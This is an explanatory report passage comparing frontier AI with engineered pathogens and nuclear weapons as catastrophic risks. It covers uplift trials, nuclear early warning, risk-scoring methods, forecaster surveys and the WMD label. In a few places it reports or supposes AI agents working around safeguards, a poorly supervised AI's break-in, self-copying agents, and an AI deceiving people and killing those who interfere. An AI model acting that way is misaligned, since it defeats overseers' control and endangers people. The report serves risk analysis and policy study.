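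Safeguards may have been much weaker in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. In their summary, they write that participants reported little difficulty, which is a stronger claim, since some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it. The trial used models from 2025, and many companies have changed their filters since.

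Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. The company blocked the scientists, although no law required it to. Most trials have tested novices rather than scientists. Filters on a company's own service also don't prevent misuse of an open-weight model on somebody else's computer.

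GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This seems sensible, since a good laboratory trial takes many months and new models come out faster than that.

### Could AI cause a nuclear war?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments won't let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would face a public outcry if they did, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI to make nuclear decisions. In a King's College London study, AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but the researchers had put the models in charge, which no government plans to do.

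This argument is convincing about launch orders, but less convincing about leaders not blindly following an AI's advice, because a leader may have no other information. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an automated system that collects the sensor data, interprets it and gives the leader a confident recommendation. A human still makes the decision, as governments have promised, but all the information comes from the machine. People also tend to trust computers too much, which psychologists call automation bias.

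This could matter most in early warning. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported a large Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic exercise contains the data expected from a real attack. Officers resolved the alarm by directly checking the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing. An AI with its own connection to those sensors might also have caught the mistake, so its assessment would depend heavily on where in the system it got its data.

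Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 99% of its alarms would then be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 91% would still be false. The improvement might also make leaders trust the remaining alarms more than they should. Engineers also can't test the system against a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one.

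AI might also help a country find its enemy's submarines, which carry missiles that are supposed to survive a first strike. An attacker would need to find all of them at about the same time. If a country has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all four is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. These figures assume that each search is independent, but a new way of detecting submarines might expose all of them at once. Britain and France each usually keep only one on patrol, so an attacker would have just one to find at sea. A government that feared losing its submarines might plan to launch its missiles sooner in a crisis, even if the enemy's tracking was worse than the government thought.

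AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. AI Frontiers points to hypersonic glide weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors and cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. AI is only one of the technologies behind these weapons, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could already arrive in about ten minutes. Lin's example of escalation is more specific to AI. If an AI system had authority to attack satellites in a conventional war, it might destroy some that the enemy also used for its nuclear forces, and the enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

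The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report based on 18 months of meetings with experts, puts such effects into a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI may increase all three factors by making attackers more capable, hiding faults in complicated systems, and leaving less time to respond. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a 20% rise in each would raise the risk by 73%. Nobody can measure these factors for nuclear war, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

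*Converging Risks* and AI Frontiers disagree less than AI Frontiers' title suggests, since both warn about how people and institutions will use AI. AI Frontiers argues that governments should stop concentrating on nuclear launch decisions by AI and work on arms races, misperception and fast weapons. The Federation also takes seriously the possibility that poorly supervised AI could become a threat in its own right. The Hugging Face break-in makes that hard to dismiss, though a nuclear command system is a much harder target than a company's servers.

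### Which nuclear uses are low risk

Lin considers a use of AI in a nuclear force less risky when mistakes matter little, businesses already do something similar, and people have time to review the output. It also helps if someone can check the output against a known right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and there is a way to limit the damage if the AI fails.

Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Planning a cruise missile's route before a war has higher stakes, but planners have time to check it. Advising a president during an attack meets almost none of them, because there is very little time and nobody can test a judgement about what the enemy intends.

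Lin expects countries to make these choices for themselves, because an agreement would be almost impossible to verify. The owner of a computer can easily disguise what its code is for. Counting chips might work for large training runs, but it would help little here because an AI warning system might need very few.

### Could AI cause human extinction this way?

RAND Corporation researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, even with every existing warhead and a nuclear winter. Pathogens were harder to rule out, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 830,000 alive, so extinction would also require reaching the survivors, many of them in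 isolated places. In the climate scenario, making enormous quantities of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does could leave nowhere cool enough to live.

The researchers could not describe a scenario in which AI would certainly cause human extinction, but they couldn't rule one out. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. This would probably take a long time, giving people a chance to notice and respond. These findings are somewhat reassuring about extinction, but much less so about a catastrophe that kills millions, which wouldn't require finding the last survivors and could happen without any AI having a goal of its own.

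### How AI could reduce the other risks

AI can also make pandemics and nuclear war less likely or less deadly. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins, which helps scientists choose what part of a virus a vaccine should target. But Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine just two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and the later stages took far longer. AI would have to speed up trials and manufacturing to make a large difference.

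AI can also look for early signs of an outbreak in news reports and medical records. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated service, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, but rated it only three out of five for seriousness. About half an hour later ProMED, whose editors are human experts, published an alert with more of the details a health official needed.

AI can help monitor treaties by searching far more satellite images and seismic records than human analysts could, though inspected states may worry about what else it finds. Lin also thinks AI could help control access to nuclear weapons by continuously checking the people who handle them for warning signs, such as debts or criminal charges, and passing doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

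### Counting a shared risk once

Someone who adds up separate estimates for pandemics and AI will count AI-assisted pandemics twice. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century is 3% and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. These numbers are invented. If one percentage point of each is the same thing, a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help, then the chance of at least one catastrophe is

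3% + 5% − 1% = 7%

and not 8%. If the two risks were independent, the overlap would be only 3% of 5%, or 0.15%, so ignoring it would hardly matter.

The overlap also makes the two hazards harder to compare, because how an analyst classifies AI-assisted pandemics changes the risk assigned to each hazard but not the total. If the analyst counts them as biological, the risk is 4% from AI and 3% from biological threats. If the analyst counts them as AI catastrophes, the figures are 5% and 2%.

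Policies raise the same problem. A policy that prevented every pandemic would cut the total from 7% to 4%, and one that prevented every AI catastrophe would cut it from 7% to 2%. These reductions of three and five points add up to eight, one more than the total, because both include the shared point. If preventing AI catastrophes meant giving up AI that helps to prevent natural pandemics, the AI policy would cut the total by less than five points.

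Partial measures overlap too. Suppose filters on AI models would stop half of all AI-assisted pandemics, and better vaccines would independently stop half. Either measure alone would cut the risk by half a point. Together they would cut it by three-quarters of a point, because the vaccines would have only half as many AI-assisted pandemics left to stop.

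## Scoring and ranking the three hazards

A government with one budget for catastrophic threats may want to know which of the three is worst overall, but none is worst on every property. Nuclear weapons destroy the most at once, contagious pathogens spread further and are easier to hide, and AI varies too much from case to case to have a fixed place. Ranking them requires deciding how much each property matters, which most published schemes avoid doing, with good reason.

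### An invented scorecard

Suppose an analyst scores each hazard from 1 to 5 on four properties, with 5 the most dangerous, and adds up the scores. The analyst is unsure how to score AI, so gives it ranges instead of single numbers. All the scores are invented.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Contagious pathogen | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate destruction | 5 | 2 | 1–5 |
| Spread | 1 | 5 | 2–5 |
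| Concealment | 2 | 5 | 2–4 |
| Difficulty of stopping | 3 | 4 | 2–5 |
| Total with equal weights | 11 | 16 | 7–19 |
| Total with destruction counted five times | 31 | 24 | 11–39 |

With equal weights, the pathogen scores five points higher than nuclear weapons. If destruction counts five times as much as each of the other properties, nuclear weapons lead by seven. The order switches when destruction counts about 2.7 times as much. An analyst who doubles the weight on destruction and one who triples it will therefore disagree about which of the two hazards is worse, even if they agree on every score.

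It is reasonable to give more weight to either immediate destruction or spread. A city's emergency planner might care most about immediate destruction, because a blast leaves no time to prepare, while someone worried about the whole world might care more about spread.

AI could come first or last under either set of weights. Its ranges allow 240 combinations of whole-number scores. With equal weights, AI comes first outright in 15 of these and last outright in 34, so it usually ranks in the middle. Destruction is the least certain score, so counting it five times moves AI towards the extremes, and it then comes first in 57 combinations and last in 105.

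Those counts treat every combination as equally plausible, which is hard to justify because high scores for spread and difficulty of stopping probably go together. An AI agent that has copied itself onto a thousand computers is harder to shut down than one on a single server.

More research might not narrow the ranges much, because they also cover different kinds of AI. A chatbot that gives bad advice and an agent that breaks into computers should get different scores. Giving each its own column would narrow the ranges and make the table more useful, but AI would no longer have a single rank.

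Choosing which properties to score also weights them. If the analyst adds difficulty of tracing the source as a property and scores nuclear weapons 1 and the pathogen 5 on it, the pathogen's lead grows from five points to nine. Destruction would then have to count more than four times as much as each other property for nuclear weapons to rank first. A long list can easily include several properties that describe nearly the same thing, which gives that thing extra weight even if the analyst didn't intend it.

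### Why adding the scores is doubtful

Scores like these are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distances between scores. A 5 for destruction means more destruction than a 4, but it could be twice as much or a thousand times as much. Adding the scores treats every step as the same size, and treats one step of destruction as equal to one step of concealment.

The ranking can therefore depend on how the analyst numbers the levels. Suppose the analyst renumbers the five levels of destruction 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, because each is about twice as destructive as the one below, and leaves the other columns alone. Nuclear weapons now total 22 and the pathogen 16. The ranking has reversed, although the weights and each hazard's level on every property are unchanged.

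*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, describes a related fault in risk matrices, which are grids that rate probability on one side and severity on the other, usually in words such as "low" and "high". Cox showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks as the larger. When the most severe risks are also the least likely, as is mostly true of catastrophic risks, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

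Addition also lets a high score on one property make up for a very low score on another, which is often wrong. A virus that nobody could obtain would pose no risk of attack, but its score would still include points for spreading easily. When harm depends on several things happening together, multiplying their probabilities makes more sense. Multiplying ordinal scores doesn't help, because they aren't probabilities.

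If one hazard scores at least as high as another on every property, and higher on at least one, it ranks above the other however the analyst weights the properties or numbers the steps on the scale. In the invented table, nuclear weapons and the pathogen each score higher than the other on at least one property, so any ranking of the two depends on a judgement about which properties matter more.

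### Rating technologies in 2017

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, rates AI and nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technologies on destructive potential, cost, complexity, dual use and how hard they are to monitor. Allen and Chan wanted to learn from how the US government had managed the earlier technologies, so they chose properties that affect whether a government can control who has a technology. Their list leaves out whether a hazard copies itself, whether anyone can trace an attack, and whether anyone can stop the harm once it starts, so a contagious pathogen would rate much the same as anthrax, which isn't contagious.

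One of their AI ratings is now out of date. They thought AI would be hard to monitor because its development has "few if any physical markers". This was reasonable at the time. That year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days. The largest training sites are now big enough to stand out in satellite images.

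The old rating is still accurate for someone running a downloaded model on one server, and it could become accurate again for training if better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed.

A single cost rating no longer works for AI, because training a leading model costs far more than copying one. A single complexity rating doesn't work either, because few people can build a frontier model but almost anyone can use one. Allen and Chan's view that AI is strongly dual-use has held up well. AI's destructive potential is still the hardest factor to judge, because there has not yet been an AI catastrophe.

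### Following a catastrophe from beginning to end

Other schemes compare the stages of a disaster instead of the features of a technology. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides each scenario into the critical systems it damages, the way it spreads around the world, and the failures that let it happen. Critical systems include the climate, the human body, food supplies and power grids. Harm can spread through air and water, through transport and computer networks, or through something that copies itself, such as a virus, a computer worm or an idea.

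One classification places eight scenarios, including nuclear war, an engineered pathogen and weaponised AI, in a grid of critical systems and ways of spreading. The grid shows that nuclear war, like an asteroid strike or a giant volcanic eruption, could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Ways to produce food without sunlight would help after any disaster of this kind, so they may deserve more attention than a separate study of each threat would suggest.

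The colour of each square in the grid shows how many scenarios it contains. The colours help to spot overlaps but would make a poor ranking. Natural pandemics and engineered pathogens count as two scenarios and nuclear war as one, so a square could look more alarming just because the list splits disease in two. Avin and colleagues, whose scheme includes no probabilities, warn that a measure that helps against several threats doesn't automatically deserve priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

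The grid also leaves out failures of prevention, because including them would divide each scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that starts because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases calls for different policies from one that starts with a laboratory leak, even if the disease spreads in the same way. A leak might involve a careless worker, an understaffed laboratory, or weak international monitoring.

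*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies each scenario by how the threat would get past three layers of defence, with one label per layer. The layers are preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it and rebuilding.

| Scenario | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it could end humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
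| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | Cascade: many steps, each fairly small | People carry it everywhere |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage: a few very large steps | The environment can no longer support people |
| A conventional war turns nuclear | Conflict | Leverage | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |
| An AI agent improves rapidly and kills people to stop them interfering | Unforeseen harm | Leverage, or a fast cascade | The agent deliberately reaches everyone |

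A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm and one that escalates from a conventional war need different remedies, even though the weapons are the same. Better warning systems might prevent the first but would do little about the second. People have more chances to respond when harm builds in stages than when a single act causes enormous harm. In an epidemic, for example, an early response can do far more good than a late one.

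Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed the AI harm as unforeseen because nobody in 2020 knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave in this way, but that label is now out of date. Today's agents are nowhere near able to wipe out humanity, but they have worked around safeguards, and AI companies test for this behaviour. Under the scheme's definitions, a future disaster of this kind would now be closer to an accident, a harm that people foresee but don't intend. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend fail-safe designs and safe operating routines for accidents, whereas for unforeseen harms they put more emphasis on looking for risks that nobody has noticed.

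The layers also give a formula for the chance of extinction:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The following numbers are invented.

| Hazard | c | g | e | Global catastrophe (c × g) | Extinction (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10% | 80% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.008% |
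| Engineered pathogen | 20% | 25% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.01% |
| AI | 5% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Of the three hazards, nuclear war is the most likely to cause a global catastrophe and the least likely to cause extinction, while AI is the least likely to cause a catastrophe and the most likely to cause extinction. Anyone who ranks them therefore has to specify which outcome they are ranking by. The chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction is much higher for AI because an AI agent could look for survivors and anticipate their plans, but this chance is also the number with the least evidence behind it.

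The formula is more useful for choosing a defence than for choosing a hazard. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the chance of extinction, so the best investment is in halving whichever is cheapest to halve. For a huge asteroid strike, g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, so money would do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say how to divide money between hazards. They also leave out how one defence can affect another. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the research that would have made the disease survivable.

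### Sorting AI risks by type

Chin classifies only AI risks, so the scheme can't rank AI against the other two hazards, although it includes the use of AI to make nuclear or biological weapons. It has seven dimensions:

- whether someone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes harm by being capable or by failing
- whether humans or AIs cause it
- whether one agent or many are involved
- whether cause and effect follow a simple line or involve feedback
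- whether the harm falls on outsiders
- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

Each answer suggests some safeguards. For example, if the harm is intentional, a company can check who its customers are. If many agents are involved, someone should map how they interact.

AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control, three of the risks that people fear most, get the same rating on five of this scheme's seven dimensions. They differ only in intent and in whether humans or AIs cause the harm. This fits Chin's purpose of finding safeguards that work for several risks, but it is little help in deciding which risk is worse. Chin doesn't assign probabilities or severity.

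Some of Chin's ratings are also hard to accept. Chin treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one risk, and rates it as linear and mostly confined to those directly involved. But an epidemic grows through feedback and mostly harms people who had nothing to do with its release. Chin's description of gradual loss of control leaves open whether the AI is capable or failing and whether the effect is direct, but the summary table gives a definite rating for both. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

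### What forecasters think

Asking people for probabilities avoids the problem of adding unlike scores, because a 4% chance of an event is twice a 2% chance of it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about disasters up to 2100. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and related subjects. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two.

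The specialists were much more worried than the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The specialists' median forecast was a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The specialists' median for an AI catastrophe was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%.

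In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The same people rank nuclear war first for catastrophe and AI first for extinction. This resembles the reversal in the invented example, except that engineered pathogens rank last for both outcomes.

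One reason to distrust the specialists' numbers on AI is that about 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters were worse at predicting AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from specialists.

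Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. People who did well on short-range questions were about as worried about the long run as those who did badly. Their record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk.

People who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so each estimate seems to partly reflect how worried the person is in general. The difference between a pessimist's AI forecast and an optimist's nuclear forecast would mostly reflect the difference between the two people, so it is safer to compare the hazards using answers from the same group.

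Estimates can also depend heavily on the form of the question. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because they knew more about the subjects or were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. Even a much smaller effect could change the ranking when estimates for the hazards differ only fivefold or tenfold.

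More recent forecasts cover the hazards separately. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), a survey of nuclear specialists, found a median estimate of 5% for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. That is about 0.24% a year, close to the 0.2% chance of a severe human-caused outbreak in 2028 that the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave in their final forecasts. But an outbreak counted as severe if it killed at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. If both estimates are right, nuclear war is by far the larger danger in expected deaths, unless most such outbreaks would kill many times 100,000 people.

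For AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5%. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording alone seems to have changed the median by a factor of two or more. A comparison with the nuclear and biological figures would need an estimate for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people and leaves humanity in charge, which neither question covered.

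Definitions of catastrophe are just as inconsistent. *Extinction of the human species* cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another of the death of a tenth of the world's population, now about 830 million people. An event that kills 100 million people meets only the lower threshold. Large pandemics and limited nuclear wars fall between the two, so mixing the thresholds in one table can change the order of the hazards even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

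### A government assessment without a total

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It estimates likelihood and consequences only where feasible, and it does not add the estimates together. A 2022 US law required the assessment, and the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, asked a research centre run by RAND to carry it out.

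Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who wrote it, summarise each hazard by its worst consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
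| Pandemic | Widespread death and illness, economic and social disruption | Human behaviour raises it; science may reduce the severity | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises society, may leave people without power | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

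The evidence column is the most useful part of the table because a total score would hide it. A 3 for a well-studied risk and a 3 for a guess add the same amount to the total. As the nuclear row shows, people understand nuclear explosions far better than AI catastrophes, but that knowledge hardly helps them predict whether leaders will start a war.

RAND's AI row needs updating. The biology uplift trials and the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in have since provided evidence about possible early steps towards a catastrophe. It is better evidence of what AI systems can and will do than of how likely a catastrophe is. Willis and colleagues list no way to improve response and recovery after an AI disaster, because they thought the possible pathways were too uncertain. That now looks too pessimistic for at least some incidents, since companies can prepare to shut agents down and isolate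 their computers.

The first consequence in the AI row, making other catastrophes worse, overlaps with the nuclear war and pandemic rows, so adding up the rows would count some deaths twice.

### When to leave out the total

Scoring each property separately, without adding up a total, is better when different people have to act on different properties. Nuclear inspectors need to know how easily a state could hide a plant. A health ministry needs to know how fast a disease spreads and how much of the spread happens before people feel ill. Neither could learn this from total scores, such as 16 for a pathogen and 11 for a bomb.

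A profile is also better than a total when the order changes under reasonable weights, or when one hazard's range covers the others, as AI's does in the invented scorecard. In those cases, a total would imply a definite ranking that the analyst doesn't have. The profile still supports some firm conclusions. In that scorecard, AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons even at AI's lowest score, and the pathogen is easier to hide than AI even at AI's highest score.

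Someone who reads a profile and then divides a budget still has to weigh the properties, but does so privately, so nobody else can check how. Publishing a total along with its weights can therefore be more honest. An analyst who does this should also show the separate scores, try several sets of weights, and say whether the ranking changes.

For dividing a budget, a meaningful unit such as expected deaths is better than points. Even then, the most dangerous hazard may not be the best place to spend money. Suppose one hazard causes an expected 1,000 deaths a year and another 200, and $100 million would cut the first by 1% or the second by 20%. Spending the money on the first would save 10 lives a year, while spending it on the second would save 40. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also distinguish the most worrying risks from the most valuable ones to work on.

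Expected deaths from AI or nuclear war are hard to estimate because the probabilities are so uncertain. Willis and colleagues recommend making detailed plans where the evidence is good enough, funding research where it could reduce the uncertainty, and choosing adaptable strategies where research can't. A government can do all three without deciding which hazard ranks first.

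## Whether AI belongs in the same class as the weapons

People who put AI in the same class as weapons of mass destruction (WMD) may mean that it could do as much harm, that it causes harm in a similar way, or that policies that worked for the weapons would also work for AI. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. An asteroid and a pandemic could each kill billions of people, for example, but quarantine would help only against the pandemic. Similarly, AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons and still need to be regulated differently.

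### Were the weapons ever a single class?

The term WMD already groups very different weapons. According to Enemark's *Farewell to WMD* (2011), a United Nations commission on conventional arms defined the term in 1948 to specify which weapons were outside its remit. The definition covers atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". A 2006 survey found more than 40 definitions. American criminal law defines the term so broadly that prosecutors have applied it to pipe bombs.

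Panofsky (1998), a physicist who advised the US government on arms control, argues in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* that lumping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together makes each kind harder to control. Defences work much better against some of them than others. In the Second World War, British air defences shot down about one in ten German bombers on each raid, which left roughly a third of the force after ten raids (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). London was badly damaged but survived. If the bombers had carried large nuclear weapons, losing one in ten would hardly have mattered, because a single bomb could have destroyed the city. Masks and protective clothing can work quite well against chemical and biological weapons, and vaccines help if the defenders know which germ to expect. Treaties ban the possession of chemical and biological weapons but let five states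 keep nuclear weapons, the most destructive of the three.

Chemical weapons fit the label "weapons of mass destruction" worst. Enemark notes that only 2 to 3% of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front in the First World War died, and that each death took more than a ton of gas on average. Biological weapons vary widely in how many people they can kill. In 1984 a cult in Oregon put salmonella on salad bars, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody, whereas smallpox could kill millions.

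The weapons differ in more than lethality. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological weapons, writes on the website Rorotoko that these weapons pose distinctive problems because they are living organisms or products of them. A small amount can cause mass casualties because it multiplies inside its victims, and an attacker has many organisms to choose from. In *Pathogens as Weapons*, Koblentz also looks at how the weapons spread between countries and whether they deter attacks, because earlier studies had concentrated on how many people they could kill.

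Critics often say the term "WMD" helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Enemark, US officials spoke of a single "WMD threat" when Iraq seemed likely to have chemical weapons but there was no evidence that it had nuclear ones. Members of Congress could therefore debate the threat without settling how large it was. Cirincione (2005) announced in *The End of "WMD"* that *Deadly Arsenals*, a Carnegie Endowment reference book, would stop using the phrase.

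Kallenborn, a security consultant, doubts that the label "WMD" is what frightens people. *In Defense of 'WMD'* cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of respondents favoured military intervention in Syria, but 63% said they would if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on civilians. This is decent evidence that chemical weapons alarm people even when they aren't called WMD, though by then officials had been calling them that for decades.

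Kallenborn defends the term WMD mainly on legal grounds. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nuclear weapons and other WMD from orbit without defining WMD, so it can cover weapons invented later. Kallenborn's example is a swarm of armed drones that choose their own targets. He puts the rough threshold for mass destruction at 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as a hand grenade. A treaty that listed only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not cover such a swarm.

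Enemark would replace the term WMD with that list, because vague wording leaves it unclear what the treaties forbid. After Michelle Bentley responded in a journal article, Enemark (2012) repeated in *The Unfinished Business of Abandoning WMD* that the term is open to political manipulation. In her later book, *Weapons of Mass Destruction and US Foreign Policy*, Bentley objects that such critics overlook how people construct political language, and she traces how the meaning of WMD has changed. The risk of manipulation is a real drawback, but a category that can take in new weapons has to be somewhat vague.

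Under the 1948 wording, an AI model would not count as a WMD, because it isn't a weapon. A drone swarm run by AI might count, and so might an AI cyberweapon that could kill people on the scale of an atomic bomb. These weapons couldn't be excluded just because they work differently from a nuclear bomb, since nerve gas and anthrax also work differently and are still classed as WMDs.

### The case for putting AI beside the weapons

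In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement is only about how serious the risk is. Pandemics and nuclear war have different mechanisms and remedies, so naming AI beside them doesn't imply that it works like either one or needs the same remedies. The signatures show that many well-informed people were worried, but not how likely they thought extinction was or how they expected it to happen. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* makes a similarly limited comparison, likening AI to nuclear technology in its irreversible consequences but not in its physics.

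A month later, Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. They thought talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

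Afina and Lewis were right that the evidence about nuclear weapons was far better than the evidence about AI, but they overstate what it shows. They write that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could make the planet unfit for people. Even in the famine modelling that produced the largest death estimates, most people would still have food after a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. The evidence on AI has also grown since 2023 through the biology trials and the Hugging Face break-in, although neither was a catastrophe.

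Waiting for hard evidence has its own risk, because a danger can be real before anyone can demonstrate it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next day. Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong.

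Hendrycks and colleagues make a more detailed case than the statement does. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which can add to a nation's power and also cause mass destruction. They think comparisons with electricity, ordinary software or the printing press leave out AI's importance for national security. They also argue that AI often helps attackers more than defenders. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen. Defenders also have to fix every flaw in their software, because an attacker needs to find only one. Power and water companies may run software with known flaws for years because they can't interrupt service to fix it or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

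Suppose a power company's software has 50 serious flaws, and the company has a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it. Its chance of fixing all 50 in time is only about 61% (0.99^50). If AI raised the chance for each flaw to 99.9%, the chance of fixing them all would rise to about 95%. So AI could shift the advantage from attackers to defenders at companies that can install fixes quickly, as browser makers do. It would help much less at a water plant whose operators can't change the software.

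From this, Hendrycks and colleagues derive a rule for which dual-use technologies to restrict.

| Who benefits more | How large the harm could become | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Any size | Let the technology spread widely |
| Attackers | Local | Open to debate |
| Attackers | Catastrophic | Limit its spread |

Under this rule, limits on lock-picking tools would be open to debate, since a burglar can rob only one house at a time, while methods for making a contagious pathogen more deadly would call for limits. The rule is more useful than asking whether a technology is a WMD, because it depends on what the technology does rather than what people call it.

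This rule is hard to apply to AI as a whole, though. The same model might help browser makers fix hundreds of flaws a month and also help someone make a pathogen. The rule favours spreading the first ability and limiting the second, but both depend on the same weights. A company that hosts the model can treat them separately, for example by blocking dangerous questions about viruses. A company that publishes the weights has to make one decision for everything the model can do. The rule is therefore a good argument against publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities, but a weak one for restricting AI in general. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for restrictions on AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction, not on all AI.

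### The case against

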